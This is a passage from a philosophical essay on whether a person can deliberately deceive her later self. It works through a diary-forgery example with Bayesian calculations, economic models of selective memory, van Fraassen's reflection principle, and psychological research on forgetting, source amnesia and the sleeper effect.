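Suppose that out of a hundred such days, Ike was brilliant on twenty, and his diary has an honest entry saying so for twelve of them. For four of the other eighty days, it has a false entry saying that he was brilliant. So sixteen days have the entry, and it is true for twelve of them.

Now suppose he learns only that someone planted the entry and would have done so however the class went. The entry would then appear on all hundred days, whether or not he was brilliant, so finding it is no evidence either way. His degree of belief returns to 0.2 because he has lost his reason for thinking he was brilliant, even though he has gained no evidence that he wasn't.

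If Ike also recalls knowing at the time that the entry was false, he has a rebutting defeater too. Suppose that on 90 percent of the days when he wasn't brilliant in class, he would leave convinced that he hadn't been, and that on 1 percent of the days when he was brilliant, he would leave with the same conviction. Then remembering that conviction lowers his probability that he was brilliant from 0.2 to about 0.003. He could reach a similar probability without remembering what happened in class if he knew that his pranks always consist of false entries, because learning that the entry was a prank would then be evidence that it was false.

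Whether 0.75 counts as belief depends on the threshold. Mele suggests that readers who think in degrees can take belief to be anything above 0.5, while Bennett, who uses "believe" for regarding something as highly likely, mentions 0.95 as a possible threshold. Ike would need a more persuasive forgery to reach the higher threshold, but his confidence would still return to 0.2 if he remembered the forgery.

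Undercutting removes only the support that the forgery added. A vainer Ike, who starts at 0.8, would rise to about 0.98 on reading the entry and fall back to 0.8 on remembering that he invented it. By Mele's standard he would still believe that he was brilliant, but because of his vanity, not the diary. As Winters said, support from elsewhere can also replace what the forgery supplied. Suppose the original Ike, back at 0.2, hears from a classmate that he was brilliant, and thinks the classmate would say so with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it weren't. His degree of belief rises to about 0.71.

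Learning what caused a belief doesn't always undercut it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, says that he believes a friend's new baby is a boy largely because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory helps explain his belief, but it is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. The explanations that undercut a belief are those that trace it to a process unaffected by whether the belief is true.

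Sturgeon argues that undercutting also requires the believer to connect the belief with the discredited source. He imagines someone who tastes milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she relies largely on smell without realising it. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and she is randomly hallucinating smells. She still thinks the milk is fine, and Sturgeon says this is rational because, as far as she knows, her opinion never depended on her nose. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's account and defends Pollock's, on which undercutting doesn't require a belief about what the opinion rests on.

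Whoever is right about rationality, Sturgeon's example suggests another way for an induced belief to survive. Suppose Ike reads the entry in March, and by June he has forgotten the diary and thinks he remembers the class itself. If he then finds the forged page, he may be amused and still think he was brilliant. He would know the entry was worthless without realising that his belief came from it.

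### Cannot believe, or should not

All of this shows what Ike *ought* to think if he remembers the forgery, but not what he *will* think. Mele moves quickly from one to the other when he states the dynamic paradox. He imagines trying to convince himself that he is a good driver by playing down the evidence against it, and asks whether he wouldn't see that his grounds were illegitimate and *therefore* still lack the belief. But someone might see that his grounds for a belief were illegitimate and hold it anyway.

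The paradox depends on the psychological claim that remembering a belief's origin undoes the belief. The worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the intention to deceive oneself would make itself ineffective. If remembering the origin only made the belief irrational, self-deceivers would still get the belief they wanted. There would then be no puzzle about how self-deception could occur, since self-deceivers are usually irrational already.

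Buckareff thinks that once a person notices she has a belief, she needs to be able to identify some evidence for it. If she can't, he says, continuing to believe will be impossible, "or at least very difficult". If continuing to believe is impossible, nobody can fool herself with a trick she remembers, and every intentional self-deceiver who relies on worthless evidence has to forget something. But if it is only very difficult, some people will manage it, and the argument for the paradox shows only that self-deception without forgetting would usually fail.

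Everyday cases that seem to count against the impossibility are often consistent with Winters's principle. People say that they got an idea from a gossip who exaggerates, or from a newspaper they don't trust, and they keep the idea. Many of them think they have since found other reasons for it, so the principle does not apply to them. Others think the gossip is right more often than chance, which is weak support, but still some. A person can know that they believe far more than such evidence warrants without thinking that nothing supports the belief. This may be part of why Winters could say that her principle is compatible with conscious irrationality.

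Ike would be in a worse position than someone who trusts a gossip, because an invented entry that he would have written whether or not it was true is not even weak evidence. If he remembered inventing it and had nothing else to go on, he would know that he had no evidence. A real exception to the psychological claim would be someone who admits that nothing supports her belief and still holds it. A nervous passenger who says she is sure that her plane will crash, and agrees that she has only her fear to go on, might be one. But it isn't clear whether she believes that the plane will crash or is just terrified that it will. If she does believe it, then knowing that a belief has no support does not always destroy it.

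Even if there are a few such exceptions, Ike cannot tell in advance whether he will be one. If he wants his prank to work, he has to assume that, as the reader, he would give up the belief if he found out where it came from, and make sure he doesn't find out.

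## Working out the origin without remembering it

Suppose Ike never remembers anything about the afternoon with the diary, just as he hoped. He still knows that he likes pranks, is good at imitating handwriting, has put false entries in his friends' diaries, and forgets most of what he does. When he reads in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class, he may wonder whether he has played the same trick on himself.

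Other self-deceivers run the same risk. Sammy, who filled boxes with evidence of friendships he never had, may notice in the care home that none of these friends ever visits. The official who destroyed her records may see that the gap in the files covers exactly the weeks the investigators are asking about. Neither has to remember the plan to start suspecting that there was one.

### How much suspicion the entry can survive

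In the earlier calculation, Ike ended up at 0.75 if he took the entry to be honest and at 0.2 if he was sure that someone had planted it regardless of how the class went. A reader who suspects a prank is somewhere in between. Let $f$ be the probability, in Ike's view before he opens the diary, that he planted such an entry for that day regardless of the truth. If he did, the entry is certain to be there. If he didn't, it is there with probability 0.6 if he was brilliant and 0.05 if he wasn't, as before. With $B$ for the claim that he was brilliant and $E$ for the presence of the entry,

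$$P(E \mid B) = f + 0.6(1-f), \qquad P(E \mid \text{not-}B) = f + 0.05(1-f)$$

At $f = 0.1$ these come to $0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64$ and $0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145$. Ike started at 0.2, so after reading the entry his degree of belief is

$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.64}{0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.145} = \frac{0.128}{0.244} \approx 0.52$$

At $f = 0.5$ the two likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.525, and the result is $0.16/0.58$, or about 0.28. The last column of the table gives the probability that the entry is a plant, given that he has found it.

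| $f$ | Belief that he was brilliant | Probability that he planted the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

A one-in-ten suspicion that he planted the entry greatly weakens it as evidence, because Ike rarely writes such entries honestly. Out of a thousand days, he would expect to have planted an entry on a hundred and to have honestly called himself brilliant on only 144 of the other nine hundred. So 41 percent of the 244 entries are plants. A duller forgery would arouse less suspicion. If he honestly writes "went to class" on nine days out of ten, the same initial suspicion leaves only an 11 percent chance that he planted those words.

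If belief means confidence above 0.5, as Mele suggests, then Ike still believes he was brilliant as long as $f$ is below about 0.12. He can lose this belief without concluding that he forged the entry. At $f = 0.15$, he would have lost it while still thinking the entry was about as likely as not to be honest.

Ike's bad memory makes this harder for him. Someone with a good memory can reason that if she had forged an entry, she would remember it. Suppose she would remember nine forgeries out of ten. Then finding no such memory reduces a suspicion of 0.1 to about 0.01, and she believes the entry almost as much as if she had never been suspicious. Ike can't rule out a forgery this way, because the prank depends on his bad memory and he knows that he would probably have forgotten.

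### A later self who knows that she forgets bad news

Economists have studied this kind of suspicion as a game between one person's earlier and later selves. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole asked why a rational person would want to hide bad news from herself, and whether she could. They trace the motive to weak willpower. People give too much weight to the effort of a hard task when it is time to start, so they give up on projects they earlier wanted to finish. Confidence in their own ability counteracts this. Someone who hears something discouraging about her ability therefore has a reason to keep it out of mind later. She can avoid reminders, dwell on praise, or look for reasons to think her critic has poor taste.

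In the model, the earlier self receives bad news with probability $1-q$. With probability $q$ she receives no news, which counts as good. If she received bad news, her later self recalls it with probability $\lambda$, which the earlier self can raise or lower, perhaps at a cost. She can lose memories but cannot invent them, so any bad news she recalls is real. The difficulty is what to conclude when nothing bad comes to mind. Let $\lambda^*$ be the later self's estimate of how often she recalls bad news. Then the probability that there really was none is

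$$r^* = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-\lambda^*)}$$

The numerator covers the cases with no bad news, and the denominator adds the cases in which bad news arrived and she forgot it. If her expected ability is $\theta_H$ without bad news and $\theta_L$ with it, her confidence when nothing comes to mind is $r^*\theta_H + (1-r^*)\theta_L$.

Take a student deciding whether to start a long thesis, and let her ability be her chance of finishing it. Suppose $q$ is 0.4, she really recalls bad news only a quarter of the time, and her chance of finishing is 0.8 if there was no bad news and 0.3 if there was. Suppose also that a supervisor told her last year that her work was weak, and she has managed to forget it.

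If she trusts her memory completely, she behaves as if $\lambda^*$ were 1. Then $r^*$ is 1 and she puts her chance of finishing at 0.8, so her earlier self has fully deceived her.

If she knows how selective her memory is, she uses the correct value of 0.25, and

$$r^* = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.4}{0.85} \approx 0.47$$

Her confidence is then about 0.54, well above the 0.3 she would have if she remembered the supervisor's remark, so the trick has partly worked. But she would also be at 0.54 if no one had ever criticised her, when 0.8 would have been right. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a child whose parents praise everything, who can never be sure of having done well. Out of a hundred such students, 45 have forgotten bad news and overrate themselves by about 0.24, while 40 never had any and underrate themselves by about 0.26. These errors cancel out exactly, so a later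 self who makes the right allowance for her own forgetting can often be wrong, but her errors average zero.

People probably fall between these two students. To allow for this, Bénabou and Tirole multiply the term for lost bad news by a number $\pi$, which runs from 0 for complete trust to 1 for full awareness. At $\pi = 0.5$, the student's confidence would be 0.62. Bénabou and Tirole find complete trust implausible, because someone who regularly avoids bad news tends to notice the habit. One of their examples is Charles Darwin, who made it a rule to write down immediately any fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones. He could know he had this tendency without being able to list the facts he had forgotten.

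Suspicion doesn't necessarily discourage the earlier self from hiding bad news. A student who already discounts her good opinion of herself is in less danger of overconfidence, so hiding one more criticism from her is less risky. The earlier self has more reason to be honest if she trusts her memory, because she might otherwise take on something hopeless. When hiding bad news takes no effort and willpower is neither very strong nor very weak, the same person could therefore settle into regular honesty or regular denial, and either habit would sustain itself. In complete denial, $\lambda^*$ is 0 and $r^*$ equals $q$, so she learns nothing from having no memory of bad news.

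Ike adds good news instead of deleting bad news. This model rules out adding good news, but Chew, Huang and Zhao extended it in 2020 to cover people who fabricate events. The diary calculation can follow the same pattern if Ike plants entries only on days when he did badly. With $f$ now the share of those days on which he plants one, his belief at $f = 0.1$ falls to 0.51, slightly lower than before. If he knew that he planted one after every bad class, his belief would be 0.13, below the 0.2 he started with, because a flattering entry would then be evidence that the class went badly.

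### Accidents as cover

A suspicious later self might go further and treat every gap in her memory as the worst possible news. Hagenbach and Koessler (2021), in *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, worked out when this suspicion would stop the earlier self from hiding information. In their model, a person can record good news as well as bad, and she cares directly about what she will believe, not only about what she will do.

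Imagine a student who gets a mark between 0 and 100 and will forget it unless she writes it down. She wants only to think well of her mark later. If she will take a blank page to mean that she got 0, she has a reason to record any mark above 0, even a 3. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that a fully honest outcome of this kind exists for several broad types of preference, because the later self can always respond to a blank with suspicion.

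But the result depends on her never losing a note by accident. Suppose that every mark is equally likely and that she loses one note in five. A blank page might now mean that she got 90 and lost the note, so it would be unreasonable to assume the worst. If she allows for both accidents and concealment, she will infer an average mark of about 31 from a blank page, so she gains by leaving out any lower mark. Hagenbach and Koessler show that under fairly general conditions, some selective forgetting always occurs once recording can fail by accident. If a mistaken belief would also lead to bad decisions, people may record the very bad news along with the very good, and leave out only the news in between.

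Real memories often fail by accident, which supports the temporal solution. A person can know that she sometimes hides things from herself and still be unable to tell a motivated gap from an ordinary one, though she can't believe as firmly as someone with no suspicions. In a footnote, Bénabou and Tirole make a similar point about the traces that hiding something leaves behind. Someone may remember that she drank a lot of wine one evening but not how much she had simply felt like drinking, so she can't tell whether she was trying to forget something.

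### What the inducer sees coming

The student doubts what her earlier self has left her. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen asked the opposite question, how a person should treat the opinions she expects to hold later. His *reflection principle* requires her to defer to them. If $P_0$ is her degree of belief now and $P_1$ her degree of belief at some later time, then

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = x) = x$$

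In words, on the supposition that she will later believe $A$ to degree $x$, she should believe it to degree $x$ now. If she is sure that she will be 80 percent confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 80 percent confident already. If she isn't sure, her present confidence should be the average of the levels she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) illustrates the reasoning with a forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news. According to his own manual, any data arriving overnight are guaranteed to bring the figure below 20 percent by morning, so there must be something wrong with his procedures.

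Ike violates the principle as he writes. He remembers leaving class convinced that he hadn't been brilliant, so on the earlier figures his degree of belief that he was is about 0.003, but he expects it to be 0.75 when he reads the entry. If he deferred to that later opinion now, forging evidence that he was brilliant would make him fairly confident that he was. He can't defer to it because he foresees that it will be wrong and knows why.

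A friend who knew about the plan could make money from it. She pays Ike one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if he was brilliant that day. Ike is glad to sell, since he values the ticket at a third of a cent. Weeks later, after he has read the diary, she sells it back to him for 70 cents, which he now considers a bargain. He has lost 69 cents whether or not he was brilliant. Van Fraassen originally defended the principle by pointing to sure losses like this, though by 1995 he no longer relied on them.

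Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that such a loss may show only that a person expects, perhaps correctly, that her own thinking will go wrong. It doesn't show that her beliefs are inconsistent. In one example, an imaginary drug, LSQ, makes people almost certain they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not become confident now that she can fly. In another, taken from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will forget this meal. Later you will think it only 10 percent likely that you had spaghetti that night, because that is how often you have it, but this is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

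Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. For everyone else there is a correction:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which she expects the later opinion $r$ to exceed what her evidence will support, judged by what she knows now. When Ike writes the entry, $r$ is 0.75 and $D_r$ is about 0.747, so his present opinion does not change. His case is closer to the spaghetti example than to the drug example, because the later Ike may reason well from the entry but will have forgotten what the earlier Ike knew about its origin.

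The correction also explains why some people can look forward to changing their minds without planning to fool themselves. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a university where the atmosphere will probably make her a theist. If she thinks her studies will teach her to notice real evidence about God, $D_r$ is zero and she should already become more confident that God exists. She is then like anyone who expects to be persuaded by good arguments, and she isn't inducing a belief in the relevant sense. If she thinks her studies will merely lower her standards, her expected conversion is no evidence about God. The same is true of the woman who takes up prayer because belief would comfort her.

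Van Fraassen defends the principle without restricting it. He says that whatever a hypnotist plants in him would not count as his own opinion, so the principle doesn't apply to it. When someone will still be in control of her thinking, he says she should commit to changing her mind only for good reasons. In his example, a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism and that his own diet will soon be deficient. Van Fraassen says the scientist should resolve to take care rather than predict that he will become a materialist.

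Neither reply helps Ike. The later Ike will weigh a diary entry in the ordinary way, not repeat a hypnotist's words, so it is hard to deny that the opinion will be his. The earlier Ike could resolve to take care, but he is trying to do the reverse. Van Fraassen accepts that people sometimes do this. He compares it to cheating on one's taxes while thinking it wrong, and says that someone who knowingly violates the principle has given up on "rationally managed opinion". That may be a fair criticism of the earlier Ike, but it doesn't show that his plan will fail.

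More recent work also allows Ike not to defer to his later self. Spohn (2023) reports that philosophers now accept the principle only under restrictions, and adds a counterpart about a person's past opinions. According to Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, the rational relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from that between two people. On that view, Ike has no more reason to defer to his later self than to a friend whose diary he has doctored. He should defer to people he takes to be experts, and he can't regard his later self as one when he is about to mislead him.

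Looking back is more dangerous for the plan. If the later Ike knew the earlier Ike's opinion of the class, he would have good reason to defer to it, because the earlier Ike had just been there. He has forgotten that opinion, but he might reconstruct it by asking what sort of person would write such an entry and whether that person had believed it.

### The stronger condition and a defence of the simpler one

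The inducer therefore has to prevent more than remembering. It is natural to read the forgetting condition as being about memory alone. The *stronger condition* is this:

The later believer must not remember how the inducer planted the belief, and she must have no general knowledge from which she would infer how it was planted.

"Infer" has to include thinking the origin likely enough to give up the belief, since Ike's confidence falls below one half well before he is sure that he forged anything. The condition says "would" and not "could" because a clue that the believer never follows up doesn't threaten her belief. Like the forgetting condition, this one is only the usual way of making sure that she doesn't regard her support as indifferent to truth. A convert who credits grace, for example, knows exactly how she came to believe and still doesn't regard her support that way.

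The second half of the condition matters most for believers who had no memory to lose, such as Ike's friends, or a trained model if it knows enough about how developers work. If the friends know Ike's reputation, they may guess what he did. An inducer's past successes are also grounds for suspicion. Bennett's Credamites forget that they willed a belief for as long as they hold it, but they remember willing beliefs they have since lost. A thoughtful Credamite with a suspiciously convenient belief therefore has some reason to wonder whether they willed it. Ike's plan would work best on an honest diarist who tried it only once, but people like that don't usually try it.

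A defender of the simple condition can reply that this makes later believers far too suspicious. Everyone knows that people flatter themselves and that memory is unreliable, but nobody checks each belief against that knowledge. That knowledge usually justifies only a small $f$, and at $f = 0.01$ Ike's belief barely changes. On this view, Ike is a special case because he is a known prankster, and forgetting is enough for almost everyone else.

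In the calculations, the later believer examines her present memories and records and asks what probably caused them. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, offers a deeper version of the reply by denying that people always have to reason this way. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he remembers neither the event nor how he learned of it. On his view, the fact itself became part of his evidence in 2005 and has stayed there, so he can reason from it without first inferring it from how his memory now seems.

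Weatherson defends this with a puzzle devised by Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a coin to decide whether a traveller, whom Weatherson calls Hugh, will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains, and Hugh knows all this. The coin sends him through the mountains, so the guardians leave his memory alone. Many philosophers think that on arrival he should be only 50 percent confident that he came that way, since he would have the same apparent memories in either case. Weatherson answers that this argument assumes Hugh's only evidence is how his memory seems to him now. If evidence can persist from the past, Hugh may still have what he learned on the mountain path.

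If that is right, the student who never received any bad news may be entitled to more confidence than the formula gives her, at least about the things she once knew and has retained. Ike isn't entitled to more confidence on the same grounds, however clear his conviction later becomes. Weatherson holds that memory preserves a fact as evidence only if the person knew it in the first place, and Ike never knew that he was brilliant, because he wasn't.

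But the paradox is about whether Ike will believe, not whether he is entitled to, and the reply handles that question better. People usually treat a belief they have held for a while as something they know, whether or not they ever knew it. When Ike opens the diary, he has to decide whether to trust the entry, and his reputation as a prankster can still stop him from believing it. If he does believe it and later forgets the diary too, he will have only the conviction that he was brilliant in class, with no entry to be suspicious of. From then on, simple forgetting may be enough to keep him believing it, unless something makes him ask how he knows.

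## How people keep a belief and lose its source

Ike has an unusually bad memory, and Sammy expects to develop Alzheimer's disease. Scott-Kakures objects that cases like Sammy's depend on "improbable contrivances", and he asks how anyone could deceive herself on purpose without them. The objection is serious if people with ordinary memories usually know where their beliefs came from, or if they forget only things they never meant to forget.

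### Trying to forget

People cannot reach some states of mind by aiming at them. *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (Elster, 1983) gives the example of spontaneity: someone who tries to be spontaneous fails because the effort prevents it. Elster argues that such states arise only as by-products of actions people take for other reasons. Forgetting seems to be another such state, since a person trying to forget that she forged a diary entry has to keep the forgery in mind.

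Lynch (2014), in *Self-Deception and Shifts of Attention*, sees no paradox here. Falling asleep is not an intentional action, but people lie down and close their eyes in order to fall asleep, and it often works. Forgetting could likewise be the intended result of another action, which many philosophers think is turning one's attention away. Lynch imagines Gloria, newly married to the charming Tony, who reads a headline linking Tony's uncle to organised crime. Tony's odd hours and vague job now make sense to her. Horrified, she shuts the paper, puts the article out of her mind and thinks about his good qualities.

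Lynch argues that ignoring the headline can change what Gloria believes only if it makes her forget it. A man who hasn't thought about a shortcut for years has forgotten it only if it doesn't come to mind when he is making the journey. Similarly, the headline would have to stay out of Gloria's mind even when she wonders whether Tony is a criminal. Ignoring the headline won't make it seem like weaker evidence either, because she would have to think about it to find an innocent explanation.

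Lynch thinks psychologists' experiments count against the idea that looking away causes forgetting. In 2001, Anderson and Green taught people pairs of unrelated words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then showed people the first word of a pair and asked them either to say the second or to keep it out of mind. On a later test, people were slightly worse at recalling the words they had kept out of mind. Bulevich and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in 2006 and failed.

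Experiments with distressing material gave the idea less support. Rassin, Merckelbach and Muris showed people a film clip of a bear attacking a man, sent them home for five hours, and told half of them to suppress thoughts of it. This half remembered the clip as well as the others did and had thought about it more often. Trinder and Salkovskis asked people to record each occurrence of an unpleasant recurring thought over four days. Those who also tried to suppress the thought recorded more than twice as many occurrences. Geraerts and colleagues had people suppress their most distressing recent memory for two minutes, and those who suppressed it most successfully were troubled by it most during the following week. These people may have differed from the others in other ways, so this last result is weaker evidence that suppression backfires.

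Later research has undermined part of Lynch's case. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews the evidence that suppressed thoughts return more often. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found this rebound. But in one of them, 18 percent of the cases showed the opposite effect. In another, 46 percent did, and the rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies. The evidence is stronger for the forgetting that Anderson and Green reported. Two meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, and it persists when researchers pay participants for every word they recall.

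The effect is still much too small to make Gloria forget the headline. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, people learned to associate objects with scenes and then tried to keep some of the scenes out of mind. When they saw the objects again, they could identify 93 percent of the scenes they had suppressed, compared with 99 percent of the others. They also recalled about 9.8 details instead of 11.1. At that rate, Gloria might forget the wording of the headline, but she would almost certainly remember what it was about. Lynch's conclusion mostly holds, though more because suppression has so little effect than because it backfires.

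### Starting a process and leaving it alone

Johnston's autonomous means are a different way to bring about the forgetting. His self-deceiver intentionally arranges her misleading evidence and takes the amnesia drug. She also intends the forgetting that follows, but it isn't something she does, because the drug works without her. In a passage that Scott-Kakures quotes, Johnston adds that her earlier acts count as deceiving herself only because of the "cooperation of future events", which here includes the drug working.

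Elster held that by-product states resist indirect attempts to bring them about. That is plausible when the attempt has to continue until it succeeds, as when an insomniac keeps checking whether she is asleep yet. An autonomous means, such as a sleeping pill, gets around this difficulty because it doesn't require her to keep checking.

Ordinary forgetting needs no supervision either, and it takes no effort. Schacter (2021), in *The seven sins of memory*, calls it transience and describes a study of 30 people with exceptional memories of their own lives. They recalled no more than anyone else about events from the previous day or week, but more about events from a month, a year or ten years before. So they keep what other people gradually lose. Ike's trick would probably fail for them, but most people could try it if they were willing to wait.

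People who want to forget how they induced a belief would have to wait without checking on their progress. In an experiment that Schacter describes, people who tested themselves on a story remembered it no better after five minutes than people who reread it, but better after two days and after a week. So an inducer who keeps asking herself whether she has forgotten the forgery is rehearsing it. This gives a practical reason for Johnston's remark that some autonomous means work only if the person doesn't attend to them as means to the belief.

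An inducer who leaves her memory alone can't choose what she forgets, so she may forget the flattering claim along with the forgery. Ike avoids this problem because his diary preserves the claim while he forgets everything about that afternoon. Someone without a diary has to remember the claim but forget its source.

### Knowing something without knowing how

People often keep a belief but forget where they got it. Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people infer it from how vivid a memory is, what setting they remember with it and whether it fits what else they know. They can easily mistake something they imagined for something they saw, or a rumour for a news report.

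A person with *source amnesia* remembers a fact but does not remember learning it. Evans and Thorn described it in the 1960s after they taught hypnotised people obscure facts, such as that amethyst turns yellow when heated, and suggested that they forget the session. Afterwards, some of them could give the right answer without knowing how they had learned it.

People may also remember a source that never existed. A week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, researchers showed more than 3,000 adults a mixture of true and made-up news stories. According to Schacter, 48 percent of them reported remembering a made-up story or the event it described. A later believer may therefore notice no gap in her memory, because she has filled it with an honest-looking origin. Winters's woman outside the tiger's room could suppose that she once had evidence and forgot it, but if she falsely remembered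 the evidence, she would not need to.

### When the reason for distrust fades

The temporal solution requires people to forget that a source was unreliable. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, when Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. They measured the soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks later and compared them with the opinions of soldiers who had not seen the film. The film seemed to have more influence after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues called this the *sleeper effect* and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, then forgotten who made it.

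In follow-up experiments, messages from untrustworthy sources kept their influence or gained a little over time, while messages from trustworthy sources lost influence. But people could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded in 1951 that people don't need to forget the source, as long as they stop connecting it with the message. A belief that survives this way is less secure than Ike's, because its holder might remember the source if someone asks who told her.

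In a classic 1978 test by Gruder and colleagues, people read a persuasive message and then one of five warnings that gave them reasons to distrust it. Some warnings said the message's conclusion was false, some contained a statement meant to make readers resist persuasion, and some did both. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reports the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary. The first column of numbers compares readers' opinions soon after the message with those of people who never read it, and the next shows how much the readers' opinions later changed.

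| Warning after the message | Persuasion at first | Later change | Recalled the warning later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that the conclusion was false | 0.40 | +0.05 | 6% |
| Statement provoking resistance | 0.34 | +0.17 | 3% |
| Note repeating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 | 3% |
| Provoking statement and repeating note | −0.02 | +0.39 | 3% |
| Provoking statement and plain note | 0.07 | +0.44 | 0.5% |

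In the last two groups, the warnings at first wiped out nearly all of the message's influence. These readers later moved towards the message by about four tenths of a standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. These are the only two increases clearly distinguishable from zero.

Almost everyone in all five groups had forgotten the warning, so forgetting it was not enough to produce a large increase. The warning also had to have held back some persuasion at first. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because a group that happens to score low on the first test will tend to score higher on the second.

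Other researchers often failed to find the effect, and a 1973 review recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 datasets from 24 reports. On average, people given a reason for distrust became only about 0.08 standard deviations more persuaded over time, with a margin of error that barely excludes zero. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. A typical study had only 27 people in the relevant group, far too few to detect such a small change, which helps explain why researchers often failed to find it.

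The increase varied widely around this average. It was greater when both the message and the reason for distrust had a strong effect at first, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message. The order matters because people who hear first that a source is unreliable may never take its arguments seriously, so the arguments have no effect that could return later. *The continued influence effect and situation models* similarly predicted that people who learned late that an informant was unreliable would store that fact separately from the story, and would lose the connection during 45 minutes of arithmetic and reading *The Great Gatsby*.

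Ike does badly on this condition, because he knew that the entry was false before he wrote it and so never took it seriously. The sleeper effect gives him little reason to expect that the entry will become more convincing with time. But his plan relies on reading the entry again after he has forgotten why he shouldn't trust it, and the sleeper experiments generally tested opinions without showing people the message again. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which found that warnings on fake news help only briefly, raises a case closer to Ike's, in which someone reads an article with a warning and later receives it from a friend without one. If she has forgotten the warning, the article affects her as strongly as it would a new reader. The pooled figure of 0.08 is therefore a poor guide to how well Ike's plan will work.

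### Forgotten evidence

Someone who has forgotten the source of a belief might still notice that she can't say how she knows it. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked whether this should worry her. In Alvin Goldman's example, Sally learned from a *New York Times* science story that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across nothing else on the subject. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. In a companion case, she got the same belief from an unreliable tabloid and has forgotten that too.

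Sakuragi explains in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* that the pair of cases challenges theories on which only a person's present state can justify a remembered belief. The two Sallys are now in the same state, so on these theories either both are justified or neither is. Yet many people want to say that only the first Sally is justified, which would mean that the belief's history matters. Dogramaci still calls the problem unsolved in *Forget and Forgive*.

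Ike is worse off than the tabloid reader, because he knew his source was bad and then forgot, while she may never have realised that hers was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists this kind of case separately, as the problem of forgotten defeat. But the dynamic paradox concerns whether he can believe, and the first Sally is more important to that question because nearly everyone is in her position about nearly everything they know. For example, few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia could say when they learned it.

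Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) considers a rule that people should give up any belief for which they can't identify an adequate justification. Since people don't keep track of their reasons, this rule would require them to give up most of what they know. Harman preferred a rule that they should give up a belief when they positively think their reasons for it were bad. Under this second rule, someone who remembers that her evidence was forged should give up the belief, but she need not if she has forgotten the forgery. Harman's rule therefore fits the minimal form of the forgetting condition, which requires only that the later believer not regard her support as unconnected to the truth.

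The same point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain belief of hers was planted, that she would have forgotten the origin if it was, and that she has forgotten the origins of 95 percent of her honest beliefs of that kind. Then her failure to remember an origin raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0105$$

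which is hardly a change at all. It would be different if the belief were about what she did last night. If she normally forgets the origin of only one such belief in ten, the same failure would raise the probability to about 9 percent. A missing origin is suspicious only where people usually remember one, so an inducer does better to plant a general fact, or to wait until the event is long past.

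### How much contrivance is left

Scott-Kakures objected to both the convenient forgetting and the timely fabricated evidence. The memory research largely answers the first objection. People without Alzheimer's disease commonly lose the source of a belief, and they commonly forget that a source was unreliable. But an inducer can't rely on losing the particular memory that would ruin her plan. Lynch points out that emotionally significant memories tend to be more vivid and last longer. Ike's prank concerns one class that hardly matters to him. Gloria has much more reason to deceive herself, so her memory of the headline is likely to last much longer.

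The second objection still stands, because a good memory for content doesn't create a forged diary or a box of letters. Everyday life offers simpler ways to plant a belief. A man might add a heroic detail to a story about his youth, tell it at dinners for twenty years, and end up sincerely remembering the detail. He used no drug or trustee, and his friends would find nothing strange about it. But he probably added the detail to entertain his guests, not to fool himself. Elster warns against a second fallacy about by-products, which is to find such a state and assume that someone must have designed it. Memory research makes it plausible that a plan like Ike's could work on an ordinary person, but the man's belief in his own story isn't evidence that anyone planned it.

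## Whether deceiving one's later self is still self-deception

Given time, a person can plant a belief in herself and forget how she did it. But the better this works, the more she resembles anyone else who has come across misleading evidence. When Ike reads his forged diary entry, he makes only the mistake his friends made when they read theirs. Several philosophers conclude that the temporal solution escapes the dynamic paradox only by describing something other than self-deception.

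### The wrong date in the appointment book

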